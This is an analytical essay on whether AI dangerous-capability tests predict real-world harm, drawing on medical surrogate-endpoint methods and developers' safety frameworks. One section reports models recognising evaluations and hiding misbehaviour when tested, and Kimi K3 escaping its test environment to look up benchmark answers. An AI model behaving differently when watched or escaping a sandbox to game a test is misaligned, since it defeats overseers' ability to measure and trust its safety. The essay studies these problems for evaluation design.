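If a company withholds a model, nobody finds out how much harm it would have done. When a company withholds every model that crosses a threshold, all its released models have the same verdict, so analysts can't validate the verdict. They can still fit a line to the scores of the released models, but they have to assume the line continues in the same direction above the threshold.

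This assumption is easier to defend if the company decides by the score alone, and much weaker if it also uses information that outsiders can't see. Suppose experts review every high-scoring model and correctly release only the harmless ones. The public data will then contain high-scoring models that did little harm, and the test will look worthless even though it identified the models that needed a review.

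Schultzberg studies a related problem with product changes. Under his rule, a company ships a change without an experiment if its test result is good enough, drops it if the result is bad enough, and runs an A/B test if the result falls in between. The company then measures outcomes only for changes with middling results. He proves that, from these data alone, the company can't rule out any share of harmful changes, from none to all, among those it ships without an experiment.

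He also simulated what happens if a test stops working. Each period, a company considered 150 changes and shipped about 19 of them based on the test result alone. The rule was meant to keep the share of shipped changes that didn't help users below 10%, and at first it was about 5.6%. From the seventh period, changes that raised the true test score by more than 2 points began to lose their benefit, as might happen if developers learned to raise the score without improving the product. The share of shipped changes that didn't help users then rose to 31%, or about six changes per period.

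The company could detect this by auditing a random sample of the changes it would otherwise ship without an experiment. In the simulation, it ran A/B tests on 40% of them:

| | No audits | 40% of shipped changes audited |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that detected the problem | 1.7% | 96% |
| Runs with a false alarm before it began | 4.7% | 2.5% |
| Unhelpful changes shipped per run after it began | 59 | 23 |

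Without audits, the company watched only its ordinary A/B tests, which included few of the affected changes. With audits, it typically noticed the problem after 3.5 periods and went back to testing every change. Updating the fitted line with the audit results was less effective. The update reduced unhelpful changes to 31 per run, but they made up 36% of the changes shipped. No rule based on the test alone could have brought that share below 21%, so the company was right to stop relying on the test.

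Audits would be slow for model releases. At about 19 shipped changes per period, auditing 40% for 3.5 periods means roughly 27 audits. A developer might need many years to make that many major releases. Auditing a smaller share would also work but would take longer to reveal a problem.

### Can a company audit a dangerous model?

Auditing a model that looked safe is fairly easy to justify because the company was going to release it anyway. The company could keep a random group of users on the old model for a few months and compare misuse between that group and users of the new model. It could also pick released models at random for an unusually thorough search for misuse, so that how hard it searches doesn't depend on the test result.

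Auditing models that looked dangerous is much harder to justify, because it would mean releasing some of them at random. This might be acceptable for spam or other mild harms, with few users, a time limit and a way to withdraw the model quickly. It would not be acceptable for biological weapons, because the possible victims have not agreed to the risk and a single attack could kill many people. Releasing the weights would be unacceptable for any severe harm, because nobody can recall them.

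Such an audit might not even provide much information. If each of 20 dangerous models had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, releasing them all would carry an 18% chance of at least one. The most likely result would still be no catastrophe, which would do little to validate the test.

A safer option is to audit models in the laboratory. A company could randomly select models from both sides of the threshold, including withheld ones, and run an uplift trial with a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task. This would show whether models that crossed the threshold help people with the stand-in task more than those that did not. It wouldn't show how much harm the models cause in the real world, but it seems the best way to get outcome data on models too dangerous to release.

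### Lowering a score on purpose

Companies can also change a model so that it does worse on a test of dangerous skills. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing material about cyberattacks from its training. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the results of a test in which models tried to exploit real software flaws:

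| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (predecessor) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (rival open model) | 85.7% |

Whether Moonshot reduced the danger depends on which model K3.1 Pro is compared with. The log odds ratio is −0.80, a clear reduction, relative to the version trained with the removed material left in, but 2.14, a much larger increase, relative to K3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with far more training on top, so the comparison with K3 combines the effects of the extra training and the removed material.

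The cuts helped if the released model does less harm than the version without them would have done. Moonshot never released that version, so there are no data on its harm. Harm could rise after the release even if the cuts helped, because K3.1 Pro is much better at hacking than K3.

More testing could still show whether the cuts are likely to reduce harm. Testers could give both versions hacking tasks that differ from those in Moonshot's test, in case the cuts mostly affected the skills that test measures. NIST, the US standards agency, has reported that K3 scored 32% on a test called ExploitBench. ExploitBench records how far a model gets in developing an attack, so it could show whether the cuts stop a model early or only at the last step.

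Testers should also give each version several attempts at every task, because single-attempt scores can't distinguish chance failures from tasks a version can't solve. If failures are due to chance, two independent attempts would raise the success rates from 81% and 90.5% to about 96% and 99%, which leaves little difference for a patient attacker. If the cuts removed the ability to solve certain tasks, extra attempts at those tasks would not help.

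K3.1 Pro also has open weights, so attackers can train it further and may be able to restore what Moonshot removed. Testers could measure this by training both versions further on public material about cyberattacks and testing them again. An uplift trial that randomly assigned people to one of the two versions would give stronger evidence because it would measure what people can achieve with each.

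Even if K3.1 Pro helps attackers less, they may use another model. DeepSeek's model scored higher than K3.1 Pro and is also open. A fall in attacks that use K3.1 Pro would therefore not prove that attacks fell overall.

### The surrogate paradox

Better hacking skills presumably lead to more harm, but reducing a model's hacking score doesn't necessarily reduce harm. *Criteria for surrogate end points* (Chen, Geng and Jia, 2007) describes a surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate improves the true outcome, yet the treatment makes the true outcome worse. The paper shows that this can happen even when a surrogate meets several strict statistical definitions. Similarly, in the CAST trial, the drugs suppressed extra heartbeats but more patients died.

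VanderWeele (2013) identified conditions that rule out the paradox. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* presents them as three questions, which also apply to Moonshot's cuts:

1. Could the treatment cause harm in a way that bypasses the surrogate? The cuts might make the model less useful to people who find and fix software flaws, or Moonshot might relax other safeguards because the score had fallen.
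2. Could confounding explain the link between the surrogate and the true outcome? Models with low hacking scores might do less harm only because fewer people use them.
3. Could the treatment change the surrogate in different people from those for whom the surrogate matters? For an AI test, the cuts might affect different hacking skills from the ones that criminals use.

The third problem is the least intuitive, but an invented example can illustrate it. A test has 100 hacking tasks, of which 90 use old techniques that no longer work on real systems and ten use current techniques that still work. Each current task a model can solve leads to 50 attacks a year. The original model solves 85 old tasks and five current ones. Its developer then replaces training material about hacking with extra programming practice, and the new model solves 70 old tasks and eight current ones. The test score falls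 from 90 to 78, but the number of attacks rises from 250 to 400 a year.

The score falls from 90 to 78, but the number of attacks rises from 250 to 400. This happens even though solving a task never reduces harm and all the harm comes from skills that the test measures. Harm rises because the change removed skills that didn't contribute to it and improved a few that did.

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives a formal set of conditions that rule out the paradox. Let S¹ and T¹ be the surrogate and true outcome with treatment, and S⁰ and T⁰ the same outcomes without it, with higher values being better. The conditions are:

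1. P(T > t | S = s) increases with s in both groups. A better surrogate goes with a better true outcome.
2. P(S¹ > s) ≥ P(S⁰ > s) for every s. Treatment improves the surrogate, or at least doesn't worsen it.
3. P(T¹ > t | S¹ = s) ≥ P(T⁰ > t | S⁰ = s) for every s. At any given value of the surrogate, treated people do at least as well as untreated people.

We can show that these conditions are enough by turning the untreated group into the treated group in two steps. First, we give the untreated group the treated group's surrogate values. By the first two conditions, this can't make their true outcomes worse. Then we replace their link between surrogate and outcome with the treated group's link. By the third condition, this can't make outcomes worse either, and the group now matches the treated group.

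The hacking example fails the third condition because the share of solved tasks that are useful to criminals rises from 5 in 90 to 8 in 78. A developer can check the second condition with test results alone but needs outcome data for the other two.

*Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) notes that conditions like these are sufficient but not necessary, so a surrogate can fail them and still give the right answer. Meeting them also rules out the paradox in the next study only if the link between surrogate and outcome stays exactly the same, which is unlikely. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (2026) therefore allows the link to change. It generates many random curves that relate the surrogate to the outcome and uses them to estimate the risk of a paradox in a future study. This method could be useful for AI tests, but researchers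 would first need outcome data from earlier releases to decide which curves are plausible.

### Models that recognise tests

Training a model to do well on safety tests could teach it to behave well only when it recognises a test. In a July 2026 OpenAI study, Williams and colleagues measured how easily GPT-5.2 could distinguish tests from real use. They compared real conversations with traditional tests, including coding problems, mathematics questions and alignment tests for deception and similar misbehaviour.

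| Sign of recognition | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of GPT-5.2 classifies the conversation as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The model writes in its reasoning that this is an alignment test | 1.20–26.80% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| The model reasons about how others oversee or grade it | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

The separate copy mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Its result shows that GPT-5.2 can recognise tests when asked, but doesn't show that it always notices them or acts differently when it does. The other two measures are closer to what the model considers during a test. A grader also judged that this kind of reasoning had affected the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated deployments.

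Recognizing a test can also raise a model's score. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 escaped its test environment in August and looked up a benchmark's answers online. A score obtained this way would overstate the skill the benchmark was meant to measure, although the escape itself is worrying.

Whether recognition biases a comparison between two releases depends on whether it affects both equally. Let p be the rate at which a model misbehaves in real use, and h the share of this misbehaviour that disappears in the test because the model recognises it. The test then measures a rate of (1 − h)p, and the effect of a release on a logarithmic scale is

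ln(p_new / p_old) + ln[(1 − h_new) / (1 − h_old)].

If h is the same for both models, the second term is zero and the bias cancels out. But if the new model hides more of its misbehaviour, the test can show an improvement when the model has become worse. Suppose the true rate rises from 10% to 12%, but the old model hides a fifth of its misbehaviour and the new one hides half. The measured rate then falls from 8% to 6%. In this example, the measured rate would fall for any h above one third in the new model.

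Across many releases, random changes in h add noise and usually lower R². Adding more tasks of the same kind would not help, because the model would recognise those too. If ln(1 − h) falls by the same amount with every release, R² on the logarithmic scale does not change, but the fitted line shifts. A release with the same test result as its predecessor would then be more harmful.

A fixed pass/fail threshold can give the wrong verdict even when h never changes. If a company's limit is 9% and a model misbehaves 10% of the time in real use, hiding a fifth of that misbehaviour lowers the measured rate to 8%, so the model passes.

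More realistic tests should reduce the problem. When Williams and colleagues used real conversations to simulate the release of a model, all three signs of recognition appeared at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. Coding work is harder to simulate because a model may use its tools hundreds of times in one task, and the tools' responses depend on outside systems. The researchers had another model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 records of coding work by OpenAI staff. They then asked a version of GPT-5.4 to tell real work from simulated work. At first, it mistook simulated work for real work only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, after the researchers gave the imitating model the original conversation, the matching code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

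A developer could use such simulations to check whether the bias cancels, by giving both models an obvious and a realistic version of the same test. In the example above, the old model would misbehave in 8% of obvious tests and 10% of realistic ones, and the new model in 6% and 12%. The old model's rate in obvious tests is 80% of its rate in realistic ones, but the new model's is only 50%, so the developer should not use the obvious test to compare the two models.

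## How strong must the link be before a test can decide a release?

A developer who has avoided all these problems and has a trustworthy R² must still decide whether a particular test result is good enough to release a model. R² measures how closely effects on the test correlate with effects on harm, but not how large an improvement on the test must be before the developer can count on less harm.

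### The smallest effect that counts

In *Surrogate threshold effect*, Burzykowski and Buyse (2006) proposed a number that is easier to use in decisions. The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest effect on the surrogate that lets researchers predict, with stated confidence, a favourable effect on the true outcome.

The six invented eye trials can illustrate the calculation. Their line was β = 1 + 0.5α, with a remaining variance of 0.7 and an R² of 0.75. For a drug that adds α letters at six months, the 95% range for its effect at one year has this lower end:

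lower limit = 1 + 0.5α − 1.96 × √0.7.

The lower limit is zero when a drug adds 1.3 letters at six months (α = 1.3), so a drug that adds more than that will very probably help at one year.

Suppose every drug's one-year effect were 3 letters worse. R² would still be 0.75, but the line would be β = −2 + 0.5α, and the threshold would rise to 7.3 letters, which only one of the six drugs reached.

Both thresholds assume that researchers know the line exactly. The original line's threshold rises from 1.3 to 3.6 letters when they allow for having estimated that line from six trials. Molenberghs, Burzykowski and colleagues (2008), in *The Meta-analytic Framework for the Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, describe the threshold for an exactly known line as a surrogate's potential validity and the threshold that allows for estimation error as its practical validity. They recommend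 looking for a threshold well within the range of effects that earlier treatments achieved. A surrogate with an R² close to 1 may be of little use if hardly any treatment can reach its threshold.

In *Surrogate threshold effect based on a meta-analysis*, Lux, Böhme and colleagues (2019) studied 16 trials of drugs for a common type of advanced breast cancer, following the rules of IQWiG, the German institute that assesses the benefits of drugs. IQWiG accepts a surrogate if the trials are reliable and the lower confidence limit for the correlation between treatment effects is above 0.85. If the upper limit is below 0.7, it draws no conclusion from the surrogate. For correlations between these two cases, it uses the surrogate threshold effect.

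The correlation between effects on progression-free survival and on overall survival was 0.72, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.90, so the threshold, a hazard ratio of 0.60, applied. A drug would qualify only if its entire confidence interval for progression-free survival lay below 0.60. In the ten trials that included previously treated patients, the correlation was almost the same, at 0.71, but there was no threshold, so no delay in progression, however long, would have been enough to predict longer survival with confidence.

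Only one of the 16 trials, BOLERO-2, would have met the 0.60 requirement. Its hazard ratio for death was 0.89, with an interval from 0.73 to 1.10, so the trial didn't establish that patients lived longer. The result is compatible with a small benefit, but it shows that even a very large effect on a surrogate doesn't guarantee a clear improvement in survival.

### A rule for shipping, stopping or testing

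Schultzberg uses the same idea in his rule for product changes. The company sets a limit on the risk of a mistake. If the limit is 10%, it ships a change when the chance that the change doesn't help users is at most 10%, and drops it when the chance that it does help is at most 10%.

Let α and β be the average effects of past changes on the test and on the outcome, and V the error variance of the new test result. With d_aa, d_bb and d_ab as before,

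A = d_aa + V

v = d_bb − d_ab² / A

ship above: α + (z√v − β) × A / d_ab

stop below: α + (−z√v − β) × A / d_ab.

The number z sets the margin of safety and is 1.28 for a 10% limit. The formulas assume that the true effects follow a normal distribution and that better test results are associated with better outcomes.

In the customer-support example, α is 0.5 points, β is 0.05, d_aa is 4, V is 1, d_bb is 0.09 and d_ab is about 0.465. That makes A equal to 5 and v about 0.047. The company ships a change if the test score rises by at least 2.94 points, and drops it if the score falls by 3.02 points or more. Results in between go to an A/B test. This table shows how the thresholds depend on R² and on the precision of the test:

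| R² | Standard error of the test result | Ship above | Stop below | Decided without an experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 point | 4.84 | −5.36 | 3% |
| 0.6 | 1 point | 2.94 | −3.02 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 1 point | 1.85 | −1.73 | 43% |
| 0.6 | 2 points | 5.18 | −5.90 | 6% |

Even with an R² of 0.9, the company would need an experiment for more than half of its changes. A stronger link lets the test decide more cases without other evidence, but there is no value of R² at which the test suddenly becomes good enough.

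A company also has to estimate the numbers in the formula from past changes. Schultzberg simulated companies doing this with a 5% limit on the share of shipped changes that failed to help. With 100 past changes, the share averaged 3.3%, but it exceeded the limit in 20% of the simulated companies. With 400 past changes, it exceeded the limit in 6% of them. An AI developer with 20 major releases would have far less data.

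### The same rule for harm

For harm, the company needs a different dividing line. It might accept a slight rise in harm from a much more useful model, but not a large one. Let δ be the largest acceptable rise. If a higher score means more dangerous skills, the company can release a model without further study when the change in its score, x, satisfies

x ≤ α + (δ − β − z√v) × A / d_ab.

One example is the set of 20 invented releases with an R² of 0.64 between changes in pass rate and changes in harm. On average, each release raised the pass rate by 1.9 points and harm by 1 report per million users. The variance of the measured changes in pass rate, which already includes noise, gives A = 89.4. The covariance is 35.1, so v is 7.6. Suppose the company accepts a rise of up to 5 reports per million, about a tenth of the average level.

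| Accepted chance of a larger rise in harm | Release without further study if the pass rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | rises by no more than 3.1 points |
| 5% | rises by no more than 0.6 points |
| 1% | falls by at least 4.2 points |

With the 10% limit, 11 of the 19 changes would have qualified, and harm didn't rise by more than 5 reports in any of them. One change, a rise of 22 points, was large enough for the company to be 90% sure that harm would rise too much, and harm rose by 7 reports. The remaining seven changes would have needed more evidence. This check is biased in the rule's favor because the rule came from the same data. Allowing for error in the fitted line lowers the 3.1 points to about 2.2.

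For this middle group, the company could avoid the risks of an A/B test by running an uplift trial or releasing the model only to organisations it has vetted.

Limiting the rise at each release doesn't limit the total rise. Ten releases that each added 5 reports per million would roughly double the level of harm, even though each stayed within the limit. The company should also compare each new model with a fixed older one.

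Statistical analysis can't determine δ or the acceptable risk, because both depend on how people weigh a model's benefits against its harms. Many of the people who would suffer those harms are not the company's customers.

### What two probabilities can tell a company

A company that keeps only pass/fail verdicts can't calculate these thresholds, but it can estimate how likely serious harm is from a model that the test cleared and from one that it flagged. If the test is useful, serious harm should be much less likely from the cleared model.

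Suppose harm counts as serious in the invented data when there are at least 50 reports per million users. All nine models above the danger threshold caused serious harm, as did three of the 11 below it. The verdict is clearly informative, but a company that knows only the verdict would assign the same 27% risk to every cleared model. That includes the first release, which passed 32% of the dangerous tasks, while the three cleared models that caused serious harm each passed more than half. The 27% estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 6% to 61%.

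In reality, no cleared release may have led to serious harm. By the same calculation as for catastrophes, if 15 cleared releases caused no serious harm, the 95% upper bound on the risk per release is 1 − 0.05^(1/15), or about 18%. If the risk were that high, the next five releases would have a 63% chance of causing serious harm at least once. If investigators notice only half of all serious harms, the upper bound doubles to 36%.

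The 18% figure is an upper bound, not an estimate, and most people have other reasons to think the risk is lower. But the record does little to settle disagreements about how much lower. Suppose one expert starts with an average estimate of 10% per release and another with 0.1%, using beta priors with parameters (1, 9) and (1, 999). After 15 harmless releases, the first expert's estimate falls to 4% and the second's stays at about 0.1%, so they still differ by a factor of about 40.

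For catastrophic harm, where the acceptable risk is far lower, neither probability is much help, so the decision has to rest on other evidence. Testers might show that a model fails at a step every attacker needs, or that people who use it in a realistic trial do no better than people without it. Such evidence can make a good case for release, but its strength depends on whether the testers have thought of the ways an attacker might succeed and have got the model to perform as well as it can.

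### How much proof does medicine require?

Regulators of medicines often act on surrogates that nobody has fully validated. FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development* distinguishes three levels of evidence:

| Category | Evidence | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | Researchers are still evaluating whether it predicts benefit | No approval yet |
| Reasonably likely | A strong biological or epidemiological rationale, but too little clinical data to validate it | Accelerated approval |
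| Validated | A clear mechanism and strong clinical evidence that effects on the surrogate predict a specific benefit | Traditional approval |

The FDA sets no R² value for these categories and judges each use separately. According to FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval*, a surrogate accepted for one drug programme will not necessarily suit another in a different clinical setting. If later trials fail to confirm the expected benefit of a drug given accelerated approval, the FDA stops accepting the surrogate for that use.

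Most tests of dangerous AI skills seem to be candidate surrogates by this standard. Knowledge of virology could plausibly help someone make a weapon, but the biology trial with 153 novices did not establish that models with high virology scores helped them finish the work. The case for hacking tests as "reasonably likely" surrogates is stronger, since finding and exploiting software flaws is part of what attackers do. But nobody has shown for either kind of test that changes in score predict changes in harm.

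Medical decisions often rest on weaker evidence than the theory requires. NICE, the body that decides which drugs the health service in England and Wales should pay for, prefers final outcomes but accepts surrogates. Wheaton and Bujkiewicz (2024), in *Use of Surrogate Endpoints in Health Technology Assessment*, reviewed 47 of its cancer drug appraisals from February 2022 to May 2023. Eighteen of the appraisals used surrogates, with 37 surrogates in total. Randomised trials supported the link to final outcomes for 11 of these, observational studies for seven, and clinical opinion alone for 12. The appraisals gave no evidence for the other seven.

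The appraisals reported a measure of association with the final outcome for only six of the 37 surrogates, and three came from a single appraisal. They quantified the expected effect on the final outcome for only two. One of the two, in melanoma, used a surrogate threshold effect. A hazard ratio of 0.77 or lower for recurrence-free survival predicted a survival benefit, and the drug's was 0.57.

NICE recommended the drug in 17 of the 18 appraisals, two of them only through a special fund for cancer drugs. Its committees did not necessarily rely on the surrogates, because many of the cost calculations used early survival data instead. Some appraisals also cited papers for an association without giving the figure. Even so, most of the correlations between treatment effects that the appraisals did report, which ranged from 0.40 to 0.95, would probably not meet IQWiG's requirement of a lower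 limit above 0.85.

American practice has similar gaps. Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* (2025) describes a review of 37 surrogate markers for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of them, nobody had published a meta-analysis that linked treatment effects on the marker to patient outcomes. Only three of the other 15 showed consistently strong associations. AI developers wouldn't be unusual in acting on an unvalidated surrogate, but medicine's precedents don't justify doing so, because some of them were serious mistakes.

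### What developers' thresholds rest on

The leading AI developers set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and promise stronger safeguards for models that cross them. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) has four thresholds: known chemical and biological weapons, new chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that could carry out sabotage, and automated research. Some are defined quite precisely. The threshold for new weapons, called CB-2 in the system cards, concerns a well-funded team that would otherwise need one of a few hundred leading specialists. The policy sets the baseline as a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so it specifies a control as well as a treatment.

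However, the policy doesn't commit to particular tests. Anthropic writes that it can't yet say in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and instead asks for a strong argument that the model is safe. This lets the company replace tests that have become too easy. But unless a test stays the same, nobody can estimate in advance how changes in its score relate to changes in harm, so the argument for each model has to rely on expert judgement about that relationship.

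In February, Anthropic (2026) said it had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automated AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out had become hard and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It published a separate report on the risk of sabotage rather than rely on those assessments alone.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical. The company doesn't release a model that reaches High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and a model that reaches Critical needs such safeguards even during development. An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends what is sufficient, and the company's leadership decides. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses catastrophic and systemic risks under Californian and EU law.

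The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the High threshold for hacking is vague and that it is unclear how much assurance safeguards must provide. It also argues that misuse through a company's own service is relatively low-stakes, because small incidents would probably come first and the company could then withdraw the model. This is plausible for many kinds of hacking but less so for a biological weapon, because the first incident anyone notices could already be catastrophic.

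In 2026, OpenAI announced that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out that a new model had hacking skills at the Critical level. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only the High level. "Cannot rule out" is a much lower standard of proof than "has shown". It seems the right standard for deciding to add safeguards, but the same evidence would be far too weak to show that a model is safe.

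In its September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. It also sets lower alert thresholds on its tests, so that a model should trigger a warning before it reaches a critical level. This works like the margin of safety in Schultzberg's rule, except that Schultzberg calculates the margin from past effects on the outcome, while a developer without such data has to judge how large it should be.

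All three companies therefore offer mainly an account of how a capability could lead to harm, tests of that capability, and expert opinion. In medicine, this kind of evidence could qualify a surrogate as "reasonably likely".

### Should companies act before validation?

The first argument for using a test before it is validated is that validation can take years. According to the Institute for Progress, a project to have the FDA qualify bone density as a surrogate in osteoporosis trials began in 2013 and succeeded in December 2025. It took that long even though doctors had already measured bone density in trials for decades, so no new trials were needed. AI developers have no such stock of data, and their models change every few months. If they waited for a validated test, they would have to release many models with no threshold.

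Wrongly failing a model is also easier to correct than wrongly passing one, because a company can relax an unnecessary filter but can't undo an attack. And even an imperfect threshold commits the company in advance to acting on the result.

The main danger of relying on a test with a weak link to harm is false assurance. In 2021, the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it removed amyloid plaques from the brain, although several large trials had shown that removing plaques didn't reliably slow the disease. An AI company could similarly treat "threshold not crossed" as proof of safety and cut back on monitoring, even though the result shows only that the model didn't do certain things in certain tests.

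Needless restriction can also do harm. A filter against biological weapons can block students and vaccine researchers, and withholding a model that looks dangerous may leave people with an older one that does more harm. Anthropic also argues that if one careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful developers will set the pace of AI development. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Since version 3.0, the company has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following those recommendations by itself. The competitive argument has some force, but any developer could use it to excuse almost any release. It also makes the commitment less clear, and clarity was one of the main reasons for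 having thresholds before anyone had validated them.

A reasonable compromise is to require less evidence for adding safeguards than for reducing them. An unvalidated test can justify extra safeguards, especially ones a company can later remove. Before reducing safeguards because a model did well on a test, the company should have evidence that the test predicts harm.

A proposal from medicine could also help keep provisional thresholds from becoming permanent. The FDA's table of accepted surrogates has more than 200 entries but doesn't include the strength of the evidence for each. The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* proposes that the agency publish this evidence, reassess it every year and drop surrogates that fail. AI developers could do the same for their tests. Next to each threshold, they could state which later outcome the test should predict, what evidence links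 the two, and when they will check the link again.
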